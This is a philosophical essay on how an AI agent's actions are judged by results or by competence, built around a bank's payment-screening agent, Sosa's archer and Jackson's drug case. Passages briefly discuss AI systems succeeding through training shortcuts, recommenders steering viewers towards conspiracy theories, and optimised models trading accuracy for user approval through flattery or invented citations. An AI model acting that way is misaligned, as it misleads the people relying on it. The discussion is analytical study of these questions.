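# Performance norms and outcome norms for the actions of AI agents

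## Judging an action by its result or by how it was done

An action meets an outcome norm if and only if it brings about the right result. A performance norm concerns whether the agent acted competently and whether the success came from that competence. People use both kinds of norm every day. A lottery pays whoever holds the winning ticket, no matter how they chose their numbers. A driving examiner fails a candidate who runs a red light, even if the candidate hits nobody.

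An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task in several steps and acts on its surroundings using tools, messages or movement. It may or may not be an agent in the philosophical sense, meaning something that acts for reasons. An action's aim is the result that determines whether it succeeds or fails as an action of its kind. Like a person, an AI agent can achieve that aim by skill or by luck. It can also achieve it by relying on a shortcut, which is a cue that correlates with success in training or testing but has no bearing on the aim.

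The distinction between the two norms comes from philosophy. Aristotle remarked that a person can write something grammatical by chance or under another's supervision, but that proficiency in grammar means writing it from one's own knowledge. Ernest Sosa told Richard Marshall in *the virtue epistemologist* that this is "in effect our concept of aptness". Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, separated actions that merely conform to the moral law from actions done for its sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, in the early 1980s Sosa began contemporary virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain what is good about a belief by the abilities or character of the believer.

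### Four blocked payments

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to screen its outgoing payments. The agent reads each order, looks up the records, and blocks or releases the payment. Its aim is to block fraudulent payments and release legitimate ones. One of its checks compares the account number in the order with the number the bank has on file for the same payee. A new number is good evidence of fraud, because a thief who wants to divert a payment has to enter an account of their own. The agent blocks a payment in each of the following cases.

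1. The diverted payment. A thief has replaced a supplier's account number with his own. The agent notices the new number and blocks the payment because of it.
2. The change of bank. A customer is sending money to her own savings account, which she has just moved to another bank. The agent makes the same check, finds a new number and blocks the payment, which is honest.
3. The grey border. The signature on an order is a forgery, but the agent does not pick this up. It blocks the payment because the order arrived as a scan with a grey border, and many fraudulent orders in its training data happened to have one. The border has nothing to do with fraud.
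4. The typing correction. The agent rightly notices that the account number differs from the one on file, and blocks the payment. The difference is innocent, since a clerk had merely corrected a mistyped digit. The payment is fraudulent all the same, because the payee is a sham firm that bills for goods it never delivers.

A bank that counts results would record three successes and one false alarm. The false alarm came from the same sound check that caught the thief, and one of the successes came from a scanner.

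### The archer

*Knowing full well* (Sosa, 2008) uses the example of an archer's shot to distinguish three ways of assessing an action. The shot is accurate if it hits the target. It is adroit if it manifests the archer's skill. It is apt if it is accurate because it is adroit, so that the hit itself manifests the skill.

A shot can be both accurate and adroit without being apt. In Sosa's example, an archer's shot manifests skill because the arrow leaves the bow at an angle, direction and speed that would take it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. A gust then blows the arrow off course, so that it would miss the target altogether, but a second gust happens to blow it back. The archer shot well and hit the target, but the hit does not manifest her skill because it was due to the second gust.

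The scheme depends on competence, a disposition to succeed reliably at an aim when one tries under suitable conditions. Sosa's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a 2007 book, adds that the disposition must have its basis in the agent, and it requires success to be highly likely in normal conditions, not certain. A competent agent can therefore fail, and an incompetent one can occasionally succeed. For example, a poor tennis player sometimes serves an ace, which Sosa ranks below the same serve from a champion in control of the stroke. It is harder to say how to tell one competence from another, and whether an AI system has any of its own. For the bank's agent, we need only assume that comparing account numbers is a reliable way to find fraud and that looking for grey borders is not.

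| Case | Accurate | Adroit | Apt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diverted payment | yes | yes | yes |
| The change of bank | no | yes | no |
| The grey border | yes | no | no |
| The typing correction | yes | yes | no |

The change of bank is a competent failure because the agent did what a good checker does but missed its aim. The grey border is a lucky success, an action that achieves its aim but not through the agent's competence.

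The typing correction is also a lucky success, but a more troublesome one, because here the agent did exercise its competence. Like the archer's two gusts, it has the structure of a Gettier case, named after Edmund Gettier, who used such cases to show that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's recipe for these cases, a belief has enough justification for knowledge, bad luck would normally make it false, and good luck cancels the bad. The agent had good evidence for its verdict of fraud. The clerk's correction was the bad luck, since it meant the evidence did not indicate fraud as it usually would, and the sham firm was the good luck that made the verdict true anyway. So an action can be accurate and adroit without being apt. The "because" in the definition is a separate condition, and philosophers still dispute what it requires in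 cases of deviant success, where an agent has the competence and gets the result but the two are connected in an odd way.

The outcome norm corresponds to accuracy, and of the four cases only the change of bank fails it. Every case except the grey border meets a performance norm that requires only competence. Only the diverted payment meets one that requires success through competence. Anyone who wants to hold an AI agent to a performance norm therefore has to say which requirement they mean, because the honest customer's blocked payment meets the first but not the second.

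### What the three measures leave open

The measures assess an action as an attempt at its aim, not whether the aim was worth having. Sosa allows that a murderer's shot may be an excellent shot. He also describes the reverse case, in which someone shoots at an attacker's head in self-defence and misses, but hits the shoulder and stops the attack. This is a poor shot, but it is worth far more than an accurate one at a circle in the sand. In the interview with Marshall, he called the assessment of an action as an attempt "telic", from the Greek word for an end, and contrasted it with "deontic" assessment, which concerns obligations and permissions. The bank's agent might block payments with perfect aptness under a policy that no decent bank would adopt, so the aptness of an action does not by itself show that the agent ought to have done it.

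It is also not obvious why aptness should matter to anyone who already has the result. Plato raised the same puzzle about knowledge in the *Meno*, since a true belief about where Larissa is will guide a traveller there as well as knowledge would. Likewise, the fraud that the agent stopped through the typing correction cost the bank as little as the diverted payment did.

Part of the answer concerns the next payment. Kant called conformity to the moral law "contingent and precarious" when it does not come from regard for the law, because the wrong ground will sometimes produce lawful actions but more often unlawful ones. He was writing about motives, but his reasoning also applies to the grey border case, since the next forged order may well not have a grey border. It does not apply to the typing correction, where the agent used a reliable check and will probably do well tomorrow. Its expected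 future results therefore give no reason to rank that block below the diverted payment. Sosa still ranks it lower, because he thinks a success that manifests competence is a better performance than a success by luck, just as a hit is better than a miss. A reader who cares only about future results can accept the demand for competence and still doubt that the further demand for aptness matters in practice.

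Sosa later added to his three measures because some agents, including many AI agents, can choose whether to act. An archer in a competition must shoot when her turn comes. A hunter, whom Sosa calls Diana, can also hold her fire, so we can ask whether she chose her shots well. An AI agent that can only block or release payments is like the archer. If the bank lets it pass doubtful payments to a human clerk, it is like Diana, and we can ask whether it kept the payments it was likely to get right. Sosa calls a shot meta-apt if it takes an appropriate risk through competence at judging risk. A shot can be apt without being meta-apt, and the reverse. Suppose a hunter who has been drinking, but can still aim well, takes a foolish shot on a stormy day. If the wind happens to drop and he hits his target, the shot is apt but not meta-apt.

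Sosa (2010), in *Knowing Full Well*, gives the highest grade to the fully apt shot, which is apt because it is meta-apt. *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?*, a critique of his later work, argues against the general principle that a performance is a better one of its kind when it is guided by the performer's awareness that it would be apt. This objection applies to Sosa's extension of the basic scheme, not to the scheme itself. Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations* still uses the three measures and the two gusts of wind, as Greco notes in a review of the same title.

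### Two meanings of "performance"

In the term "performance norm", "performance" means an action considered as an exercise of skill, such as a pianist's performance. Psychologists and AI researchers often use the word instead for the score that a person or system gets on some occasion. They contrast this with competence, the capacity that the score is supposed to reflect. A child who can add may score badly when tired, and a language model may score well on a test whose answers were in its training data.

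On that usage, a "performance target" is usually an outcome norm. If the bank's engineers require the agent to decide 97 payments in 100 correctly, they are measuring results, so a correct block based on a grey border counts as much as any other correct block.

### Reasons to block

Competence concerns the ability behind an action. To describe the considerations behind it, philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason is the consideration the agent acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives an example in which the two differ. The fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax, but her motivating reason is that it will profit her husband's low-sugar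 drinks company.

*Reasons and motivation* (Parfit, 1997) uses a canal to illustrate how a person can have a motivating reason without a normative one, or the reverse. Someone who jumps in because of a false belief has a motivating reason to jump but no normative reason. Someone who has not noticed that the canal is frozen has a normative reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know about the ice.

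Leaving aside whether an AI agent can have motivating reasons, we can ask which fact favoured blocking each payment and which consideration led the agent to block it. The agent blocked the diverted payment because a stranger's account number had replaced the supplier's, and that same fact favoured the block.

With the change of bank the agent again acted on the new number, but whether the number was a reason to block depends on the kind of reason one has in mind. Some philosophers separate objective reasons, the facts that a well-informed adviser would take into account, from subjective or apparent reasons, which make an action reasonable given what the agent believes. An adviser who knew that the customer had moved her savings would have told the agent to release the payment. The agent had only an apparent reason to block. (One could also describe the new number as a real reason that the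 fact of the move defeats. Either way the facts taken together favoured release.)

The case of the grey border is closer to that of the corrupt minister. The forged signature was a normative reason to block, but the agent missed it, as Parfit's man missed the ice, and blocked because of the border. The minister, however, treats her husband's profit as a point in favour of the tax, whereas the border may have caused the block without the agent treating it as a point in favour of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers such cases with the term "explanatory reasons", which explain an action whether or not they favoured it or motivated anyone. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. His belief in it explains the killing, and no reason favours the killing.

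In the typing correction case, the fact that favoured blocking the payment was that the payee was a sham firm. The agent did not know this and acted on the changed digit, which was only an apparent reason. Suppose instead that the agent first concluded that the payment was fraudulent and blocked it on that ground. Although the conclusion was true, it is disputed whether the agent acted on a real reason. In a similar case, a man glances at a clock that reads five, does not realise that it has stopped, and leaves for his appointment. By chance, it is five. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as contentious, the fact that it was five did not guide him, because he did not know it. On that view, the fraud did not guide the agent either.

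In these four cases, the apt action is also the only one in which the agent acted on the fact that favoured it, but this match is not guaranteed. In a philosophical thought experiment, Norman is clairvoyant but does not know it, and he has no evidence for the beliefs his clairvoyance gives him. *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?* grants that such beliefs can be apt because he reaches the truth through a reliable ability, even though he lacks good reasons for them. A payment agent that detected fraud just as reliably, but without evidence, would raise the same difficulty.

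The three measures also apply to things that cannot have reasons. Sosa extends talk of good and bad performance to hearts, thermostats, puppets and bridges. A bridge earns credit for surviving a storm if it stood because it was well built, and not just because the storm died down in time. On his account, a thermostat has an aim, but the aim gives it no motivating reason. If a torch held nearby makes the thermostat cool a room that is already cool, one can call the torch's heat its "motivating reason", but Sosa regards this as a metaphor because human motivation is so much more complex. One can therefore judge whether the payment agent's blocks are accurate, adroit or apt without deciding whether the agent resembles the thermostat or the bank clerk.

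For the clerk, the question of reasons is partly moral. The philosopher Velleman contrasts two of Kant's shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants more customers, while the other would rather cheat and gives it only because cheating is forbidden. Their customers get the same change, but Kant held that only the second man's act has moral worth, the kind of credit that depends on why someone did the right thing.

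## What an AI agent's action is judged against

The four examples of blocked payments assumed a known aim for the bank's agent. For a real system, someone has to settle the aim before judging the agent's actions, because the aim determines which result is right under an outcome norm and what the agent should be competent at. The aim could come from several sources, and these can conflict.

The aim of Sosa's archer comes from the kind of action she is performing, since shooting at a target means trying to hit it. This aim is constitutive, meaning that without it the action would not be the kind of action it is. Similarly, screening a payment means trying to tell whether it is fraudulent. The difficulty is that one action can be of several kinds. Sosa's example of a shot in self-defence fails as a shot at the head but succeeds as a way of stopping the attack.

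An AI agent's designers built it for a purpose. During training, developers repeatedly adjusted the agent and kept the changes that raised its score, so whatever they scored could also count as its purpose. Its user gives it instructions. It may also fill a role that people used to fill, such as that of a payments clerk, who has certain duties to customers whatever the manager says.

Suppose the engineers built the payment agent to stop fraud. They trained it on the decisions of past reviewers, who had little time and let small invoices through unchecked. The operations manager tells the agent to clear the queue by six. At ten to six it reaches a small invoice from a firm that nobody at the bank has dealt with, and the firm is a sham. The agent can release the payment, block it, or hold it until a clerk comes in the next morning.

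| Source of the aim | Release | Block | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action: telling fraud from honest payment | failure | success | no verdict yet |
| Designers' purpose: stopping fraud | failure | success | success so far |
| Training: agreeing with past reviewers | success | failure | failure |
| User's instruction: clearing the queue by six | success | success | failure |
| Role: treating the customer as a careful clerk would | failure | success if the customer gets an explanation | success |

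None of the three actions succeeds on every line. Whether the agent was competent also depends on the choice of aim. Suppose it releases the payment because it has learned that small invoices get approved. The release is apt as a prediction of what the reviewers would have done, since it succeeds through a reliable ability to predict them. But it fails as an attempt to stop fraud, and the agent has no competence at stopping frauds of this size. A bank that never states the aim can therefore describe the same release as skilled or inept.

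### Obligations that come from functions

Designers can leave out something that a system plainly ought to do, so their purpose can be an incomplete standard for judging its actions, even though it seems the natural default. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) offers a way to rank the sources that deals with this problem. Policy documents usually define trustworthy AI by a list of features such as safety, fairness and explainability, and Simion and Kelp ask what qualifies a feature for the list.

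Existing accounts of what makes people trustworthy have proved hard to extend to machines. Annette Baier explained trustworthiness by goodwill and Nancy Potter by virtue. A factory robot may have neither, yet one can sensibly ask whether it is trustworthy. Katherine Hawley required only that a trustworthy person avoid commitments she will not fulfil. One could treat a system's design plan as its commitments, but then a cancer-detecting program whose designers left the simplest tumours out of the plan could miss them and still count as trustworthy. A self-driving car with no commitments, not even to drive its passenger to City Hall, would also count as trustworthy.

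On Simion and Kelp's account, an AI system is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its function-based obligations to do that task. The closer its disposition is to that maximum, the more trustworthy it is. Calling a system trustworthy outright means that it comes close enough for the tasks that matter, and the context of the conversation determines which tasks matter and how close is close enough.

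The obligations come from two kinds of function. Anything with a function ought to work in the way that reliably fulfils that function in normal conditions. A design function comes from the designers' intentions, and a thing can have one without ever performing it, as failed inventions do. A selected function, which Simion and Kelp call an "etiological" function, comes from a history of success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts pumped blood, this benefited the animals that had them, and the benefit helps explain why hearts still exist. Cutting is both a design function and a selected function of a kitchen knife.

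In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) illustrate functional norms with the heart. It ought to beat at a certain rate, and when it does so in normal conditions, it ought to pump blood. The first requirement concerns how the heart works and the second concerns the result, so a functional norm contains something like a performance norm as well as an outcome norm.

When a system's design conflicts with the function it was selected for, Simion and Kelp give priority to the selected function. Cancer-detecting programs continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that cannot recognise simple tumours is malfunctioning even if it follows its design perfectly. The account also explains why the lists of features vary. A credit-scoring system plausibly should explain its decisions to applicants, because they need to know how to improve their scores.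 A diagnostic system may need to explain much less to patients, since few of them could follow the explanation.

The overriding rule is harder to accept in the case of the payment agent, whose training selected for agreement with the reviewers. If that training is the history that determines the agent's function, the agent has a selected function of letting small invoices through. This function overrides the engineers' purpose, so the release at ten to six was proper functioning. Simion and Kelp can avoid this result by considering the longer history of systems that screen payments. Banks keep such systems because they stop fraud, and the reviewers' habits do not explain why the systems exist. The tumour case seems to require this longer history, since it depends on what programs of that type have done.

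But Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, explains the same case by the system's training. Developers update a diagnostic system against a measure of accuracy, and the system is valuable to them to the extent that it does well on that measure. Training and the longer history give the system the same function only if the developers chose a good measure. The first system of a new type has no such history, so on Simion and Kelp's account it would seem to have only its design function and whatever function its training gave it.

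### When the function works against the user

Carter objects that Simion and Kelp's account has trouble specifying which functions create obligations. Some AI systems have representational functions, such as diagnosing tumours or recognising faces, and succeed when their output matches the facts. Others have practical functions. DeepMind optimised AlphaCode to write useful programs, and YouTube optimised its recommender to keep people watching. If practical functions create obligations, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even though it has steered viewers towards conspiracy theories. If only representational functions do, Simion and Kelp can deny that the recommender is trustworthy, but they also have to deny that AlphaCode and most other AI systems are trustworthy, which seems too harsh.

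Rune Nyrup, to whom Kelp and Simion also reply, worried that some systems have practical functions that work against the people who rely on them. A gambling firm might build a system to find customers who cannot stop betting and send them offers. Those customers should trust the system less the better it fulfils its function.

Kelp and Simion count practical functions, so they accept that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare the recommender to a trustworthy gang member, who carries out a killing swiftly when the boss orders one.

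Sosa said much the same about the murderer's excellent shot, and the reply is sound as a way of grading attempts. It is less useful to a viewer deciding whether to rely on the recommender, because she needs to know whether its aim suits her. Nyrup's alternative, which was meant for people in her position, derives an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it participates in, on the grounds that the system plays a role there like a human's.

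Kelp and Simion doubt that this helps. A practice can achieve its social function and still do harm, as recommending videos may. Nyrup suggests in response that a social practice might by definition benefit everyone or let people hold each other accountable. But then the recommender may not belong to a social practice at all. Kelp and Simion also point out that machines have taken over human roles in manufacturing without coming under moral norms. They think moral norms govern what people do with an AI system, including whether they use it or change how it works.

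The comparison with manufacturing does not carry over easily to the payment agent. A welder on an assembly line owes little beyond a good weld, so hardly anything is lost when a robot takes over. But a payments clerk who blocks a customer's money owes the customer an explanation. If an agent blocks the money and gives no explanation, someone at the bank has to. Whether the duty to explain belongs to the agent or the bank matters little to the customer, but it affects how the agent's action is judged, because only on a view like Nyrup's would the agent's silence count as a fault in its action.

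### Whether a function obliges

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi asks the more basic question of why having a function should oblige anything to do anything. Suppose a bioengineer shapes a woman's mind so that she devotes her life to navigating vehicles, and her skill at it keeps her alive. Navigating is her function, but she has no obligation to do it. A satnav program is in a similar position, since its makers programmed it to navigate and it continues to exist because it navigates.

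Choi considers two answers that Simion and Kelp could give. The first is that the program has a positive attitude towards navigating well, but that would only make it rational for the program to navigate. The second is that the program has a duty to preserve itself because it has a duty to benefit people. But if the only ground for the duty to benefit people is that someone programmed it to do so, the argument assumes what it had to prove.

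Kelp and Simion answer that having a function does not by itself oblige something to fulfil it. A satnav that nobody installs guides no one, but it breaks no norm. On their view, it ought to be the case that a satnav guides drivers when it is functioning normally in normal conditions. This corrects Choi's statement of their view, but the woman in the example can also be functioning normally in normal conditions, and she still has no duty to navigate.

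A functionalist should concede that "obligation" is too strong a word for what functions create. The "ought" in "a heart ought to pump blood" expresses a standard that a heart can meet or fail to meet, not a duty. We can likewise judge whether the woman navigates well or badly without concluding that she must navigate. Grading an AI agent's action requires only this weaker "ought".

Choi also objects that the account ignores good conduct beyond the call of duty, which philosophers call supererogatory. Suppose two devices are equally disposed to navigate, but only one has an obligation to do so. The other seems at least as trustworthy, but on Simion and Kelp's account its disposition adds nothing to its trustworthiness. Kelp and Simion respond that on most theories of supererogation there is some obligation to do the supererogatory act, even if nobody may enforce it. They also compare two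 nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. Parents may prefer that nursery without thinking it more trustworthy. The example is convincing about stickers, but Choi's second device provides navigation itself, not a small extra.

### Goodwill and the people around the system

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, keeps goodwill as a requirement for trustworthiness. On this view, AI technology without goodwill can be reliable but not trustworthy. The whole network can be trustworthy, including the technology, its designers, the companies and the legal and social institutions around it, if the technology is reliable and the other agents involved are trustworthy. To support the goodwill requirement, Song appeals to the idea that trust can be betrayed but mere reliance cannot, since it seems odd to say that a diagnostic program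 betrayed its patients.

Kelp and Simion find it less odd. They borrow an example from Hawley, in which John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will do so again, but they are not entitled to expect it of him, and if he stops they may feel disappointed but not betrayed. They would be entitled to expect it only if a norm supported the expectation. Functional norms apply to AI systems, so people can be entitled to expect things of them. Kelp and Simion also point out that people ordinarily say they trust their cars. They object to Song's network proposal because it would have to call a network trustworthy if every person in it has goodwill and every machine in it is reliable, even if the network treats a group unjustly.

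The sandwich example explains why trust differs from prediction, but it does not show that a machine can betray anyone, since a person can be entitled to a working washing machine and feel only annoyance when it breaks. Song's proposal also has a practical advantage when the aim is in doubt. The engineers who built the payment agent, the reviewers whose verdicts trained it and the manager who wanted the queue cleared all belong to the network, and each contributed one of the conflicting aims. *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) later reworks the network account as an analysis of utility in several dimensions.

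### Reasons for a smoke detector

Settling a system's aim does not settle whether any fact can be a normative reason for the system to act. *Reasons for Non-Agents* (Watkins 2024) argues that there can be normative reasons for things that are not agents, contrary to what philosophers have generally assumed. For example, there is a reason for a smoke detector to sound when smoke reaches it, and for a Venus flytrap to close when an insect stimulates it, though neither is an agent.

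If Watkins is right, a popular theory of reasons faces a problem. On this theory, which Way (2015) discusses in *Reasons as Premises of Good Reasoning*, a reason to do something is a premise of good reasoning towards doing it. The theory has to allow for outweighed reasons, and Way proposes to do this by letting good patterns of reasoning be defeasible. A new account number could then be a premise of good reasoning towards blocking a payment even when the customer's change of bank defeats it.

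*The Reasoning View*, published by Cambridge University Press, sets out a general form of the theory. A consideration is a normative reason for someone to do something just in case it could serve as a premise in that person's own good reasoning towards doing it. Now put the smoke detector in the person's place. A detector cannot reason, so there is no possible good reasoning of its own in which smoke could be a premise. According to the theory, then, smoke is no reason for it to sound. Anyone who agrees with Watkins that smoke is such a reason has to reject the theory in this form, and a better definition of good reasoning would not save it, because the detector does not reason at all. (The theory has other critics. Logins, in *Normative Reasons without (Good) Reasoning*, presents two separate counterexamples to it.)

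Appealing to good reasoning in general, instead of the detector's own, would not obviously help a defender, because it is hard to see whose reasoning could end in the detector's sounding. The better reply is that the reasons belong to people. Smoke gives the people in the house a reason to want the alarm to sound, and the risk of fire gave the manufacturer a reason to build a detector that sounds when there is smoke. "There is a reason for the detector to sound" may be a short way of saying this. Schmidt (2020), in *Where reasons and reasoning come apart*, describes it as widely accepted that normative reasons must be able to guide agents towards the responses they favour. Smoke can set off a detector but cannot guide it in that sense.

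This reply works better for the detector than for the flytrap, because no one built the flytrap and perhaps no one cares whether it eats. For the flytrap, the defender has to say that closing is good for the plant, or that closing is the trap's function, but deny that this is a reason to close. The disagreement is then partly about how to use the word "reason", since the defender can accept that the plant does well to close.

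The dispute matters less for the payment agent than it might seem. Even if the stranger's account number was not a reason for the agent to block the diverted payment, it was a reason for the people at the bank to want it blocked. Either way, we can ask whether the agent did what the reasons favoured, which is a separate question from whether it responded to those reasons.

### Whether the norms are the system's own

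Every candidate aim for the payment agent came from people. Popa thinks, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that this holds for AI systems generally. They can pursue goals and perhaps set their own sub-goals, but people set the goals that the sub-goals serve. Popa's example is a program that monitors a user's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. Overestimating the risk makes sense if the goal is to get people to seek help, and that goal belongs to the designers. An animal's goals, such as survival, do not come from a designer. Popa still grants AI systems a minimal kind of agency, but not moral responsibility.

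Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether its standards of success are its own. In supervised learning, where a system learns from examples people have labelled, people supply both the standards and the evaluation. The payment agent is such a system. A reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards, so it can evaluate a course of action by its results, but people still write the function that assigns the rewards. Some researchers have built agents that generate rewards internally, for example for getting better at predicting their surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as progress but not full autonomy. They draw on the enactive view, which treats cognition as a body's skilled engagement with its environment. On this view, an agent's own norms arise from its need to keep itself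 going.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes the stronger claim that systems built by optimisation cannot respond to norms at all. Sarma mainly targets language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs and developers then train the model to produce outputs that would rank highly. Sarma argues that a system that responds to norms must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can make up for crossing them. It must also be able to stop when such a boundary is under threat, even if carrying on has the highest expected value.

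Sarma argues that an optimising system can neither treat a value as non-negotiable nor stop because a norm forbids it to continue. Training has to combine accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single number, so if accuracy contributes 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. The system also refuses only when refusal is the output that scores best. For a payment agent of this type, the rule "never pay an account on the sanctions list" would amount to a heavy penalty that a sufficiently urgent request from a manager could outweigh.

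The arithmetic describes how developers train such a model, but it is doubtful that it also describes the trained model. A language model in use computes probabilities for the next piece of text and ordinarily does not use the reward model that scored it in training. Training may leave it with a tendency to sacrifice accuracy for approval, and may also leave it with a firm disposition never to make certain payments. One has to test the model to find out. Natural selection also favours a single quantity, reproductive success, yet it produced people who refuse to do certain things whatever they are offered. Sarma replies to comparisons with people that human agents use optimisation without being wholly determined by it, whereas maximising an objective determines everything these AI systems do. But whether this is true of a trained model is the question in dispute.

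Evidence from failures also does not settle whether a system has the capacity for norms. Sarma holds that outside observers can show that a system lacks this capacity but never that it has it, and points to flattery and invented citations as signs that it is lacking. People flatter and make things up too, and Sarma does not conclude that they are incapable of responding to norms. The bank could also add a line of code that removes the option of paying a listed account, however large the reward for paying it. Sarma counts such a filter as control from outside, which is right if the agent is the language model alone but less clearly right if the agent is the whole system that the bank runs.

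A functionalist can accept Sarma's conclusion and still keep the standards. A heart can malfunction even though it cannot respond to norms or hold anything sacred. Likewise, the standards that make the payment agent's release a failure apply whether or not the agent can recognise them, so imposed aims are enough for judging its actions. But the functionalist has not explained how the agent could hold itself to those standards.

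This may not require standards with a special origin. A human payments clerk gets the aim of stopping fraud from the bank, along with her job. If anything makes the aim hers, it is that she can ask whether it is worth pursuing and refuse an instruction that defeats it. For example, even with her manager waiting, she could leave a sham firm's invoice in the queue and tell him why.

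## Which norm decides what an agent ought to do

Everyone at the bank may agree that the payment agent is there to stop fraud but disagree about what it ought to have done with a particular payment. When the customer moved her savings to another bank, the agent blocked the legitimate payment because the account number was new. One manager thinks the agent ought to have released the payment because it was legitimate. Another thinks the agent ought to have blocked it because the information it had pointed to fraud. A third also approves of the block, but because a good checker would have done the same.

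The managers disagree about what makes an action right. The first thinks the right action is the one with the best actual result. The second thinks it is the one with the best prospect on the agent's evidence, meaning the possible results and how likely the evidence makes each of them. The third thinks it is whatever competence would produce. Philosophers call the first manager's "ought" objective and the second's evidence-relative. They also call the two views "objectivism" and "subjectivism", though some writers use "subjectivism" for the view that an action's moral status depends partly on the agent's motives. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* expressly sets that sense aside.

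### Jackson's drug case

In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Jackson (1991) tests these answers with a medical example. Jill is a doctor, and her patient John has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

To see what the answers prescribe, suppose that partial relief is worth 80, a complete cure 100 and John's death −1000.

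| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1000 | −450 |
| C | −1000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For drug B it is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450.

Suppose B is in fact the cure. On the objective answer, Jill ought to give B, but on the evidence-relative answer she ought to give A. The competence answer is also A, since a competent doctor does not choose at random between a cure and a poison.

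Most people think Jill ought to give A, but she knows that A is not the best drug in either column. If the objective answer is correct, she can be certain that giving A is wrong. Telling her to maximise her chance of doing the objectively right thing would not help, because B and C each have a 50% chance of being right and A has none. The chances need not be exactly even for A to be the better choice. If p is the probability that B is the cure, giving B has an expected value of 1100p − 1000, which exceeds A's 80 only if p is above about 98%.

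For the payment agent, holding a doubtful payment for a clerk is the equivalent of drug A. Every payment is either fraudulent or honest, so either blocking it or releasing it at once would have had a better result than holding it. On the objective answer, it is therefore always a mistake to hold a payment, and few banks would want an agent that accepted that answer.

The competence answer and the evidence-relative answer agree about Jill but disagree about some other agents. Suppose a medical student is alone with a patient who needs an operation. A competent surgeon would operate, but the student would probably botch it, so on her evidence she ought to call for help. A rule to do what a competent person would do seems to require her to operate. We could amend the rule to require what someone with her limited skill would do if they were competent at judging risk, but this is already close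 to requiring the option with the best prospect on her evidence.

A further problem arises when conditions do not suit the agent's competence. If the agent learns that last night's update corrupted the bank's file of account numbers, its usual check is no longer a good guide, and its competence at comparing numbers does not determine what it should do instead.

Jackson's own theory is evidence-relative. He uses it to defend consequentialism, the view that the right action depends on the value of consequences, against the objection that it leaves no room for favouring friends and family. People can predict how their actions will affect a few people they know well much better than how they will affect strangers. So someone who wants to do good may have reason to concentrate on those close to them, even if some act for a stranger would have done more good in a way they could not foresee.

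### Rightness, method and blame

An objectivist can accept that Jill would be sensible to choose drug A, because the standard that makes an action right is different from the procedure a person should use to decide. Jill cannot tell which drug meets the standard, and a procedure that avoids deadly gambles will serve her patients better over a career than guessing. The objectivist also separates blame from wrongness. Jill acts wrongly if she gives A, but she is not to blame. If she gambles on B, she is to blame for risking John's life, even if B cures him and was therefore the right choice.

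This reply explains advice well. Suppose a pharmacist who knows that B is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give him B." He seems to be answering her own question, and correcting her if she had decided on A. A defender of the evidence-relative answer can say that his remark gives her new evidence and so changes what she ought to do. But this does not explain why his remark seemed true before she heard it.

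The reply is less convincing about Jill's decision before she gets any advice. She wants to act rightly, knows that giving A is wrong, and gives A anyway. Conscientious people do not usually do what they know to be wrong. Graham, who defends objectivism, answers that some wrongs are worse than others, and that a conscientious person will commit a minor wrong rather than risk a grave one. Giving A falls 20 short of the best result. Giving B or C carries an even chance of giving the poison, which falls 1,100 short, so the expected shortfall is 550.

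The answer works, but it makes the objectivist give the same advice as the evidence-relative view. The best result available is 100 whichever drug is the cure, so a drug's expected shortfall is 100 minus its expected value. That is 20 for drug A (100 − 80) and 550 for drug B (100 + 450). Ranking the drugs by smallest expected shortfall therefore gives the same order as ranking them by highest expected value. The same holds in other cases as long as the choice does not affect how likely each state of the world is. The two sides then agree about what Jill should choose but disagree about whether to call her choice right.

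Gathering information raises the same issue. Suppose a laboratory test would show which drug is the cure, but the delay would lower the result by 5 points. Testing first would give a result of 95, which is the best Jill can do on her evidence. Objectively, she ought to skip the test and give B. The objectivist can consistently reply that the test belongs to her decision procedure. But then a designer who wants to know when an AI agent should look something up, wait or ask a person must rely entirely on the decision procedure for the answer.

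In *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, Hajek raises a more basic worry, that the foundations of objective consequentialism are dubious. To rank actions by their actual results, one needs to know what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, and it is not obvious that there is always a definite fact about this. Hajek considers restricting the theory to short-term consequences described in fairly general terms, or using probabilities, either objective or based on evidence. An outcome norm for screening payments is already restricted in the first way. Whether an order is fraudulent is usually settled by the time the agent reads it, so applying the norm does not require working out what the customer would have done years later.

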